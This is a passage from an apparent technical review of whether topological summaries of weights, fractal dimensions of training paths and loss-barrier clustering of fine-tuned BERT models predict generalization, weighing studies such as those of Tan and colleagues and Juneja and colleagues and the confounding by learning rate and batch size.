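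*Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares topological summaries of weights with conventional measures, which the earlier studies of weights did not do. Gogulapati trained 15 small networks on Fashion-MNIST, five with correct labels, five with labels shuffled once at the start, and five with labels reshuffled every epoch. A classifier then predicted the labelling condition from measurements over the first five epochs. Its accuracy was 60.0% with topological summaries of the weights, 66.7% with conventional measures such as norms, distances and training loss, and 60.0% with both. Guessing would give 33.3%.

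The difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is one network out of 15, so it does not show that the conventional measures are better. The classifier also had 1,090 topological features to choose from and only 12 networks to learn from in each round, so it could easily have missed a useful signal. One possible signal is the total persistence of loops in the third hidden layer. Averaged over training, it was 4.36 with correct labels, compared with 2.74 and 2.58 in the other two conditions, and it was higher with correct labels for all five random starts. With only five starts, though, the chosen test cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625, so even a perfectly consistent difference could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

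Larger experiments on other measures give reason for caution. *Position* (2025) reports that routine perturbations can disrupt the predictions of many measures computed from a trained network's weights, such as norms and the curvature of the loss. The measures it names are not topological, but neural persistence has a similar weakness because it depends on the size of the weights. For functional graphs, the more pressing question is whether the 0.93 on 54 networks would hold after controlling for depth.

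## Does the shape of the training path predict generalization?

A network's weights trace a path during training, and several theorems link the shape of that path to the generalization gap. A later study tested whether learning rate and batch size explain the link, which is the kind of control that the competition results lacked. All of this research measured accuracy or loss on data from the training distribution, and none of it measured goals.

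### Why a simpler path should mean a smaller gap

Most of the networks in these studies learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm picks a random batch of training examples, calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the weights in that direction. The learning rate controls how far they move. Because the batches differ, the weights keep jittering after the loss has levelled off, so late training traces a jagged path through a space with one dimension per weight.

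Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, treat this path as a random fractal, a set that stays rough at every scale. A line has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2, but a fractal's dimension can be a fraction. They propose that the generalization gap depends on the path's dimension and not on the number of weights, which may be in the millions.

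The argument works by covering the path with small balls of radius δ. If a small move in weight space barely changes the loss, we only need to check that training loss is close to true loss at each ball's center. For one fixed setting of the weights, the average loss over n training examples is usually within about 1/√n of the true average. For N settings at once, the largest error grows only to about √(log N / n). Covering a path of dimension d takes roughly N = (1/δ)^d balls, so log N is about d log(1/δ). The largest error anywhere on the path is therefore about √(d log(1/δ) / n), which depends on the path's dimension but not on the number of weights.

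The first theorem of Şimşekli and colleagues makes this exact. It assumes that the loss lies between 0 and B, that it changes by at most L times the distance moved in weight space (a Lipschitz condition), and that d is at least the dimension of the path for every possible training set. It also needs some regularity conditions on the set of paths. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ,

worst gap on the path ≤ B √( (2d log(nL²) + log(1/γ)) / n ).

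With 50,000 training examples, B = L = 1 and the small γ term left out, a path of dimension 2 gives a ceiling of 0.029, and one of dimension 1 gives 0.021. Setting d to the number of weights, say ten million, would give a ceiling of 66, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. But the theorem holds only when n is "sufficiently large", and nobody knows in advance how large that is. Real networks may also have an enormous L.

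Şimşekli and colleagues estimated the dimension by modelling the jitter as heavy-tailed noise, in which most steps are small and a few are huge. Heavier tails give a lower dimension because the path consists of tight clusters joined by rare jumps. They trained VGG networks with 4 to 19 layers on CIFAR-10, and networks with lower estimated dimensions tended to have smaller generalization gaps. The 4-layer network had the fewest weights but the highest dimension and the largest gap. The experiment varied depth along with learning rate and batch size, so depth could be a confounder here too, as in the functional graphs that clustered by depth.

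### Reading a dimension from a slope

*Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to model the noise by using the persistent homology dimension. For a finite set of points, let E_α be the sum of the H0 lifetimes, each raised to the power α. Equivalently, E_α is the sum of the minimum spanning tree's edge lengths, each raised to the power α. The persistent homology dimension of a path is the smallest α (strictly, the infimum) for which E_α stays below some fixed bound for every finite sample of points from the path. For bounded sets it equals the box-counting dimension, which the covering argument uses.

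A line and a square show why this definition gives the right answer. For n points spaced evenly along a line of length 1, the spanning tree has total length 1, whatever n is. For n points spaced evenly over a unit square, neighbours are about 1/√n apart, so the tree's n − 1 edges add up to about √n, which grows without limit, while the squares of the edge lengths add up to about 1. The ceiling therefore exists once α reaches 1 for the line and 2 for the square.

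For a set of dimension d greater than 1, E₁ grows roughly as n to the power (d − 1)/d. On a plot of log E₁ against log n, this is a straight line with slope m = 1 − 1/d, so d = 1/(1 − m). The line segment has slope 0 and dimension 1, and the square has slope 1/2 and dimension 2. A slope of 1/3 means a dimension of 1.5. (For other values of α, the formula is α/(1 − m).) Birdal and colleagues save the last few hundred or thousand settings of the weights, draw random subsets of increasing size, compute E₁ for each subset, and fit the line.

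The estimate depends only on the line's slope, so the path's size does not affect it. Making every step ten times longer shifts the whole line up without tilting it. The estimate also uses only clusters, not loops.

For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Birdal and colleagues report Kendall correlations between dimension and gap of 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of networks that the two quantities rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Birdal and colleagues also added the dimension to a small network's training loss as a penalty. Test accuracy rose at most learning rates, with the largest gains where training otherwise went badly. But in those cases the penalty may have helped the network fit its training data without narrowing the gap.

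Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, dropped the Lipschitz condition, which real networks may satisfy only with an L so large that the bound is uninformative. They instead defined the distance between two settings of the weights as the average absolute difference between their losses on the training examples. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit without changing the output can move a network far in Euclidean distance, but it doesn't move the network at all in this loss-based distance. On AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the loss-based dimension had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.93 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.86 for the Euclidean dimension.

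Dupuis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the path of a real training run has dimension zero, because it contains finitely many points. They treat it as a sample from a hypothetical continuous path. The theorem applies to the continuous path, but the measured slope comes from 5,000 discrete steps.

### The information term

The covering argument has a gap of its own. It assumes that someone fixed the ball centers before seeing the data, but the path depends on the training set. A network could find a path on which training loss is misleadingly low at every point. The bounds pay for this dependence with an extra term, and in simplified form they all look like this:

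worst gap on the path ≲ √( (dimension + information term + log(1/ζ)) / n ),

where the bound holds with probability at least 1 − ζ. The information term is usually the total mutual information between the training set and the path. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any joint outcome is more likely than it would be if the two were independent. In the bounds of Şimşekli and colleagues and of Birdal and colleagues, an assumed constant M does the same job, and Şimşekli and colleagues concede that the assumption behind it is hard to verify.

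This term can outweigh the others. If each of the n training examples takes one of ten equally likely values, and the path reveals the whole training set, then there are 10ⁿ possible training sets, so the factor is 10ⁿ and its logarithm is about 2.3n. Dividing by n leaves 2.3, and the ceiling is at least 1.5 whatever the dimension, even though the loss can't exceed 1. Nobody knows how close real training comes to this case. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) calls the term essentially intractable for the optimizers people actually use.

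Even a computable bound would not guarantee that dimension correlates with the gap. The bound only limits how large the gap can be, so a network with a lower bound can have a larger gap. For example, two networks with bounds of 40 and 60 points could have gaps of 12 and 8 points. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether dimension predicts the gap.

### The 6×6 grid

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, repeated the experiments of Dupuis and colleagues. They trained networks with all 36 combinations of six learning rates and six batch sizes, and continued for 5,000 steps after convergence to record the path. For California house prices and MNIST, they used fully connected networks with five or seven layers and ten random starts per combination. For CIFAR-10, they used AlexNet with one random start per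 combination. In the classification tasks, they considered a network converged once it classified every training image correctly.

They then compared the two dimensions with two non-topological quantities, the norm of the final weights and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The table gives Spearman correlations with the gap.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Weight norm | Learning rate / batch size |
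|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

A strong negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a strong positive one if the sign is known. On the image tasks, therefore, the ratio of two numbers that the experimenter chose before training predicts the gap better than either dimension does. On house prices, the ratio predicts the gap poorly, but the weight norm predicts it better than both dimensions do. The weight norm's correlation with the gap changes sign between the two kinds of task, so it isn't a general-purpose measure either.

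The AlexNet result of −0.31 contradicts the 0.93 that Dupuis and colleagues found. A few networks with high learning rates had very high loss-based dimensions and small gaps, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why these appeared in their runs but not in the earlier ones. One of their checks suggests that noise is part of the answer. They recorded 15,000 steps after convergence and estimated the dimension separately for each third. The rankings of AlexNet runs from the first and last thirds had a correlation of 0.92 for the Euclidean dimension but only 0.14 for the loss-based one, so the loss-based dimension is too inconsistent to reliably predict anything else.

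### Partial correlation, with eight networks

The ratio correlates almost perfectly with the gap, so the training settings are obvious possible confounders. A higher learning rate changes how the weights jitter, which changes the estimated dimension, and it also changes how well the network generalizes. The dimension and the gap could therefore be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Suppose four networks are trained with a low learning rate and four with a high one. In the low group, the dimension is 1.9 or 2.1 and the gap is 19 or 21 points, with one network for each of the four combinations. In the high group, the dimension is 1.4 or 1.6 and the gap is 9 or 11 points, again with one network for each combination. Dimension and gap have a correlation of 0.91 across all eight networks, but within either group, knowing the dimension does not help predict the gap.

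A partial correlation detects this by subtracting from each quantity the value predicted from the learning rate, which here is the group average. The remainders are ±0.1 for the dimension and ±1 for the gap, in every combination, so their correlation is zero and the learning rate accounts for the entire original correlation of 0.91.

Tan and colleagues did this for house prices and MNIST, one batch size at a time, which gave 24 tests for each dimension. The partial Spearman correlation was significantly different from zero in 8 of the 24 tests for the Euclidean dimension and in 17 for the loss-based dimension, which Tan and colleagues say may be the more suitable measure. On the seven-layer MNIST networks, the loss-based dimension's partial correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 across batch sizes.

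But seven of those 17 significant results were negative, all on house prices, and the strongest was −0.82. In those cases, among networks with the same batch size and after adjustment for learning rate, a higher dimension went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Only significant results with the right sign support the measure, which leaves ten out of 24.

If the gap depends on the learning rate along a curve and the regression fits a straight line, subtracting the regression's prediction leaves some of the learning rate's influence in place. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a second test based on conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when two quantities are independent once the learning rate is fixed. They compared its value with the values obtained by shuffling results only among networks with the same settings. They found no dependence between dimension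 and gap in 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, but did find it in 20 of 24 on house prices. However, this statistic can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks as dimension increases, and the partial correlations on house prices mostly had the wrong sign.

Failing to find a dependence doesn't prove independence, particularly with ten networks per setting. Tan and colleagues also published no partial correlations for AlexNet, so we don't know how much of its 0.85 comes from the learning rate.

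### When the settings stay the same

Two further experiments kept learning rate and batch size constant so that neither could confound the results. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained some networks to memorize random labels for images, then trained them normally on the correct labels. This adversarial initialization produces networks that fit their training data but generalize worse than networks that start from ordinary random weights. A useful measure should assign them a higher dimension.

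For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were higher for the networks that generalized worse. For the five-layer network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both were lower. This is more damaging than a vanishing partial correlation, because in these two cases someone who used either dimension to choose between two networks with the same design and settings would have chosen the wrong one. Tan and colleagues found no pattern that explains which cases fail.

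The second experiment varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. As width increases, test accuracy can rise, fall and rise again, a pattern known as double descent. The generalization gap instead moved steadily in one direction through the critical range. The Euclidean dimension tracked the double descent in test accuracy, the loss-based dimension was unstable, and neither tracked the gap. This result is weaker evidence than the first because the experiment used only three random starts per width and some networks never fitted their training data completely.

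### The defenders' reply

The best reply is that Tan and colleagues tested the wrong quantity. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, by Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, shows that the fractal bounds never applied to training in discrete steps. It proves bounds that do apply, using E_α itself instead of the dimension. A second bound uses positive magnitude, which roughly counts the distinct points in a set at a given scale. For two points a distance r apart, the positive magnitude at scale s is 2/(1 + e^(−sr)), which is close to 1 when the points nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart.

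These bounds hold for every n and don't require the fractal regularity conditions. They still assume a bounded loss and a Lipschitz condition for the chosen distance, and they still include the information term. The loss-based distance always satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

The experiments used vision transformers (image classifiers built on the architecture behind language models) and networks that process graphs. The team started from trained weights and recorded 5,000 further steps for each cell of a 6×6 grid of two settings. They report granulated Kendall coefficients, which compare only networks that differ in one setting and then average over both settings. The averages below use the loss-based distance.

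| Network and data | Persistent homology dimension | E₁ | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Andreeva and colleagues conclude that topological measures are "robust proxies for generalization" and call their critics' experiments limited. The table gives their conclusion some support for the newer measures, but it supports the critics on the persistent homology dimension. On the ViT networks, the dimension ordered the generalization gaps correctly when only the learning rate varied (0.93) but mostly backwards when only the batch size varied (−0.67). E₁ ordered them mostly correctly in both cases (0.95 and 0.67), so it isn't simply a stand-in for the learning rate or the batch size.

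Granulated coefficients do not rule out confounding, however. When only the learning rate varies, it can still affect both quantities. Computing partial correlations within each setting would require several random starts for that setting. The main comparison also has no row for the learning rate, the batch size or their ratio.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the correlation is so strong. In Leroux and colleagues' version, E₁ enters the bound through the term 2B √(2 log(1 + K·E₁) / n), where K = 4L√n/B. With n = 50,000 and B = L = 1, doubling E₁ from 10 to 20 raises this term only from 3.8 to 4.0 percentage points. E₁ has so little influence on the bound that something else must explain the correlation.

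That something could be size, because E₁, unlike the dimension, is a total length and grows when the steps get longer. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same measure to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. E₁ correlated well with their generalization gap, but it also behaved very similarly to a measure based on gradient norms, which set the length of each step. If the two measures are interchangeable, the spanning tree adds nothing to the prediction.

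Defenders can also fairly object that the partial correlations could miss a real effect because the estimates are noisy. If the learning rate changes the path's dimension, and the dimension in turn changes the gap, then holding the learning rate fixed leaves only small differences between random starts. On the five-layer MNIST networks, the Euclidean rankings from the first and last thirds of the longer recording had a correlation of only 0.45, so the noise was considerable. This objection does not explain the failures on the adversarial initializations, where the differences in the gap were large and predictions from the dimension were still wrong in two of the three cases.

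### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced the information term with a stability parameter, which measures how much the losses along the path change when one training example is replaced. Unlike mutual information, this parameter can be estimated by retraining on slightly altered data. However, the resulting bound improves more slowly as n grows and holds only on average over training sets.

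For a vision transformer and a graph network, the estimated ceilings ranged from 48 to 105 percentage points, while the actual worst gaps ranged from 4.6 to 12.8. The ceilings were 8 to 15 times the actual gaps, though six of the eight ceilings were below 100. Tuci and colleagues avoided estimating L by calculating the ceilings from the stability parameter and the number of training steps, without E₁ or positive magnitude. These results show that stability-based bounds can be informative, but not whether topology makes them tighter. In a separate experiment, E₁ correlated with the gap, but less strongly for larger training sets.

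Work from 2026 has mostly moved to other notions of dimension. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and Şimşekli, 2026) proves a bound using a "sharpness dimension" based on the curvature of the loss. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (Florindo and Misturini, 2026) computes a fractal dimension from the frequencies in the weights' movements and reports a strong correlation with the generalization gap on CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. Given Tan and colleagues' findings, such a correlation is weak evidence unless it holds after controlling for the learning rate. *Emergent Low-Dimensional Topological Dynamics Dictate Generalization and Escape Mechanics* (2026) returns to persistent homology, computed in a subspace of at most 12 dimensions, but describes its bound as "not a practical generalization diagnostic".

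### Why the bounds stop at the training distribution

These theorems all assume that the training examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and that the true loss is the average over that same distribution. The first step of the covering argument depends on this, because an average over n examples is close to the true average only if both are taken over the same distribution.

When conditions change, the difference between loss in the new situation and training loss splits into two parts:

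(new loss − true loss on the old distribution) + (true loss on the old distribution − training loss).

The bounds apply only to the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. Neither the dimension of the training path nor more data from the old source limits how much the error changes when the source changes. A classifier could have a guaranteed gap of two percentage points and still misclassify every photograph from a new camera without contradicting the theorems. Extending them to a new source would require an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

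Predicting how goals generalize poses a further problem, which affects the loss-based measures most because their distance depends only on losses on the training examples. If two networks have the same loss on every training example at every step, their paths have the same loss-based dimension, E₁ and positive magnitude, however differently the networks would behave elsewhere. This would apply to the coin-seeking and right-running CoinRun agents if they were equally good on every training level throughout training. Euclidean distances between weights could still differ between the two agents, but the theorems connect those distances only to the generalization gap.

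## Does the loss surface reveal which rule a model has learned?

Two networks can reach almost the same loss in different parts of weight space. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that a language classifier's location in weight space can predict which rule it applies to unfamiliar sentences. Equally accurate classifiers can follow different rules, so a rule is closer to a goal than accuracy is. But a classifier doesn't pursue anything, so this finding is not evidence about goals.

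### Barriers and basins

The loss surface gives every setting of the weights a height equal to its loss. To compare two trained networks of the same design, with weights A and B, we can measure the loss at (1 − α)A + αB as α goes from 0 to 1. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on this line minus the average of the two endpoint losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and we can say they share a basin.

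*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova et al., 2024) gives a toy example with a single weight θ and the loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)². The loss is 0 at θ = −1 and θ = 1 but rises to 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. The paper also derives an approximation for real networks. If two networks are a distance d apart and the loss has curvature c at both ends along the line between them, the barrier at the midpoint is about cd²/8. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the estimated barrier. The approximation is rough when networks are far apart (it gives 4 instead of 1 in the toy example), but Singh and colleagues report that it is reasonably close for image classifiers.

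The barrier between two training runs depends on when they separate. Singh and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, copied it at different points in training, and continued the copies with the data in different orders. Copies that separated at the start ended up with a wide, high ridge between them, while copies that separated after 15 epochs had only a small bump. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even a tiny change to the weights early in training reliably makes otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. One might therefore expect copies of a model that has already trained for a long time to stay in one basin.

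### Classifiers that differ only in random seed

Juneja and colleagues found an exception. They studied copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on one of three tasks. One hundred copies were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), 100 whether two Quora questions are duplicates (QQP), and 48 whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Within each task, the copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and, except on CoLA, the starting weights of the final layer.

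Diagnostic datasets can help show which rule a model uses. "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. The lexical-overlap part of HANS, a diagnostic set for MNLI models, consists of such pairs. Its constituent part tests whether a model accepts any grammatical unit of the first sentence as implied by it. For example, "If the rain stops, the match will start" contains "the rain stops" but does not imply it. PAWS similarly tests QQP models on pairs of questions with the same words in a different order.

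The researchers first took the five MNLI models that did best on lexical overlap and the five that did worst. Straight lines between the weights of models in the same group crossed little or no barrier in ordinary MNLI loss, but lines between models in different groups tended to cross one.

### The convexity gap

The ordinary barrier can miss a hump in the loss between two networks. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line between them is 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss never rises above the endpoints, so the barrier is zero, even though there is a hump of 0.15 between the two dips. This happens in practice because mixing two networks often produces a better one. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring barriers from the dips.

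Juneja and colleagues define the convexity gap, which looks for the largest barrier on any part of the line:

BH(A, B) = max over α of [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B) ],

CG(A, B) = max over γ and β of BH(γA + (1 − γ)B, βA + (1 − β)B),

where L is the loss and α, β and γ run from 0 to 1. BH compares the loss with a straight line drawn between the endpoint losses. In the example, BH is 0 and CG is 0.15.

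They measured the loss at steps of one tenth along the line between each pair of models, using 512 randomly chosen examples. They then applied spectral clustering, which uses the table of gaps to assign coordinates that place models with small gaps close together, and divides the models into two clusters. The clustering used no HANS or PAWS results, so it was not fitted to the behaviour it was meant to predict.

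### How well the basins predicted the rule

The table gives the average score in each cluster. F1 and the Matthews correlation measure classification quality, and a perfect score on either is 1.

| Task and test set | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary data (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI models on HANS lexical overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary data (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
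| QQP models on PAWS (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary data (Matthews correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, sentences from other sources (Matthews correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

On MNLI, 12 models fell into the smaller cluster. They were only half a point worse than the larger cluster on ordinary data, but got a third as many HANS lexical-overlap pairs right. Even the larger cluster got just 30.1% right, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so calling it "generalizing" overstates how well it did. On the constituent pairs, the models that did well tended to be in the smaller cluster instead. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat sentences as unordered bags of words, while those in the larger one use grammar, including a misleading grammatical shortcut.

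The main rival predictor was sharpness, the largest rise in loss that a small change to the weights can cause. Many researchers have proposed that flatter minima generalize better, but this is disputed. Sharpness predicted lexical-overlap accuracy much less well than a model's position relative to the two cluster centres did. The correlation between position and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.65 with 256 examples per measurement and was stronger with the full 512. Clustering by the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap gave a correlation of magnitude 0.49. Convexity gaps in the training loss also predicted lexical-overlap accuracy, so the measurement doesn't need held-out data.

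However, sorting models into basins doesn't show which basin has the unwanted rule. The smaller cluster did worse on lexical overlap on MNLI, but on CoLA it was a single model that did better than all 47 others on sentences from new sources. Identifying the basin with the unwanted rule took a diagnostic set, and building one requires knowing what that rule might be. Membership is also defined relative to other models, so a developer who can afford only one training run has nothing to compare it with.

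### When membership settles

Juneja and colleagues repeated the measurement at three stages of fine-tuning on QQP. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre during training. Some models that followed the shortcut but lay near the boundary moved towards the better cluster. More training therefore does not stop the most typical shortcut-followers from using the shortcut, and their final rule may be predictable early. But early predictions would be wrong for some models near the boundary, and the study did not test such predictions on a new set of runs.

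### Rule or general quality?

The models in the smaller clusters on MNLI and QQP were also slightly worse on ordinary data, so basins might simply separate better models from worse ones. Juneja and colleagues raise this objection and reply that every MNLI model in the smaller cluster was at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on lexical overlap, while the best of them on ordinary accuracy was only 1.0 below.

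That comparison depends on the single best model in the smaller cluster. The cluster averages instead differ by 2.5 standard deviations on ordinary accuracy and 1.9 on lexical overlap, which favours the objection. On QQP, ordinary performance separates the clusters better by either method, and the averages differ by 7.0 standard deviations on ordinary data and 2.4 on PAWS. Juneja and colleagues accept that reliance on word overlap may not be what distinguishes the QQP basins. They also warn that they measured convexity gaps and ordinary performance on the same data, which could exaggerate the link between the two.

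The constituent pairs are better evidence for a difference in rules, because models that did well on them tended to do worse on ordinary data. If some models were simply better than others, they would tend to do better on both. Still, a weaker model might avoid grammatical shortcuts because it failed to learn the grammar they depend on. The missing test is to predict HANS accuracy from accuracy on ordinary data alone, then measure how much knowing a model's basin improves the prediction.

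### A ring-shaped valley

The prediction depends on the loss along straight lines between networks, but topology doesn't distinguish straight paths from curved ones. For example, a network with two weights, x and y, and the loss (x² + y² − 1)² has zero loss everywhere on a circle of radius 1. Two networks on opposite sides of the circle have a barrier of 1 between them, because the straight line passes through the centre. The barrier is 0.25 if they are 90 degrees apart and below 0.005 if they are 30 degrees apart. But any two networks on the circle are also connected by a path around it along which the loss stays at zero. H0 persistent homology therefore finds one connected piece at every threshold and can't distinguish these pairs.

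Real networks resemble the ring in this respect. Researchers have found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image classifiers. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports such paths for an image generator and for a small model that matches images with captions. Juneja and colleagues easily found them between BERT models from different basins. Ordinary loss stayed almost constant along these paths, but loss on the lexical-overlap pairs peaked partway along. Counting connected low-loss regions therefore reveals little about which rule a model follows, because a single region contains models that follow different rules.

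This contradicts an early argument for applying topology to loss surfaces. *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology* (Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues, 2019) argued that if a low-loss path connects two minima, "their predictions are somehow equivalent". That may be true of training data, but the BERT paths show that it can fail on unfamiliar data. Ordinary loss can also fail to reveal improvements on unfamiliar data. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) joins language models trained with the optimizers AdamW and Muon by a path with only a small barrier in ordinary loss. On text from another source, networks partway along the path did better than the endpoints would suggest.

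The barcode of a loss surface also stays the same under any continuous stretching or bending of weight space, as Barannikov and colleagues point out. But bending can turn a straight line into a curve and so create or remove a straight-line barrier, which means these barriers are geometric rather than topological. Applying persistent homology to the table of convexity gaps could show the two clusters as a long bar in H0, but that would only repeat single-linkage clustering, and the information would still come from the straight lines.

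Juneja and colleagues also tried a simpler measure than the convexity gap, the Euclidean distance between two models' weights. The clusters were again very clear and predicted the rule. They suggest that basins may matter because they force models apart, in which case distance would be the property most closely tied to the rule. The two measures are hard to separate because barriers grow with distance, but they are not interchangeable. Distance rises with the convexity gap at a different rate within clusters than between them, which would not happen if all the models sat around one perfectly round ring.

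### Barriers that disappear when units are reordered

A barrier can also separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two ReLU units can output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The weights into the units are 1 and −1, and so are the weights out of them. Swapping the units leaves the output unchanged but turns both pairs into −1 and 1. Halfway between the two versions, every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

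Researchers try to remove such barriers by reordering one network's units to match the other's before mixing the weights. *BUMP* cites a 2023 result in which this entirely removed the barrier between independently trained networks. Juneja and colleagues tried this kind of matching on the units within each attention head of their BERT models, and found that the best match kept the original order. This is plausible, since all the models started from the same pretrained weights. They concede that a reordering they didn't try might still connect the basins.

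Newer architectures have further symmetries. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for more of them and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers, and between GPT-2 language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports a low barrier for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but a much higher one for OLMo-7B. The higher barrier alone doesn't show whether the OLMo models work differently or the matching was incomplete.

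### Planting a shortcut in images

Experimenters who plant a shortcut in the training data know the rule in advance. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position gave away the label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while those trained on unmarked images ignored it. Curved low-loss paths joined the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not, even after the networks' neurons were reordered.

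Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks have a loss barrier between them after accounting for symmetries, they must rely on different features. They prove this only for a simplified one-hidden-layer model, and they don't claim the converse. Networks that use different features can sometimes be linearly connected, so two models with no barrier between them may still follow different rules.

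The two kinds of network also saw different training data, which could cause a barrier. Juneja and colleagues avoided this problem by varying only the seed. In a second experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned box-reliant networks on unmarked images. With small or medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. With a large learning rate, they crossed a barrier and stopped relying on it. The learning rate may confound this result, since it affects both how far the weights move and how much the network relearns.

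In a third experiment, Lubana and colleagues changed the barrier directly. They added one term to the fine-tuning loss that rewards a barrier between the new network and the old one, and another that pulls together the average representations of marked and unmarked images. They started with networks trained on data in which 60% of the images carried a box. To test reliance on the box, they kept it in place and swapped the picture behind it. After ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the networks still gave the label indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. With the extra terms, this fell to 8.75%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, while accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 75.7% to 74.1%.

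This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the second term also contributed to the effect. The method was less effective in harder conditions. On CIFAR-100, with boxes on 90% of the training images, the networks still followed the box 46.0% of the time.

### Persistent homology of the surface itself

Persistent homology can also describe the loss surface directly, with valleys as the clusters and the loss as the threshold. If two valleys have minima at 0.1 and 0.3 and the lowest pass between them is at 0.7, the shallower valley is born at 0.3 and dies at 0.7, so its persistence is 0.4. The lowest pass is never higher than the highest point on the straight line between the minima, and it may be far lower, because the straight line is only one possible route.

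Barannikov and colleagues computed such barcodes for networks with two to seven hidden units. The losses ranged up to about 200, but all the minima and their passes lay below 1, and lower still in deeper networks. The paper mentions a correlation between lower barcodes and better generalization but gives no data for it.

Larger networks have too many weights to explore in full, so researchers measure the loss on a slice of weight space through the trained network. Xie, Geniesse and colleagues (2024) used two-dimensional slices in *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* and found that higher average persistence could accompany either better or worse performance. Removing the shortcut connections from an image classifier lowered both its average persistence and its accuracy, which fell from 92% to 90%. In networks trained to solve a physics equation, average persistence rose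 as the problem became harder and the networks began to fail.

Two-dimensional slices can also make connected valleys look separate. In *Landscaper*, Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found valleys that looked disconnected in three dimensions but were connected in five. Five dimensions are still very few for a network with millions of weights, so some of the remaining barriers may also be artefacts.

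Chen and colleagues propose a summary called SMAD. It divides each valley's persistence by the total range of losses, multiplies the result by the share of sampled points in that valley, and averages over valleys. Low values mean a smooth surface. Removing shortcut connections raised SMAD about fortyfold, whereas Xie and colleagues had found that removing them lowered average persistence in the same kind of network. Whether a topological summary rises or falls can therefore depend on how it weights the valleys.

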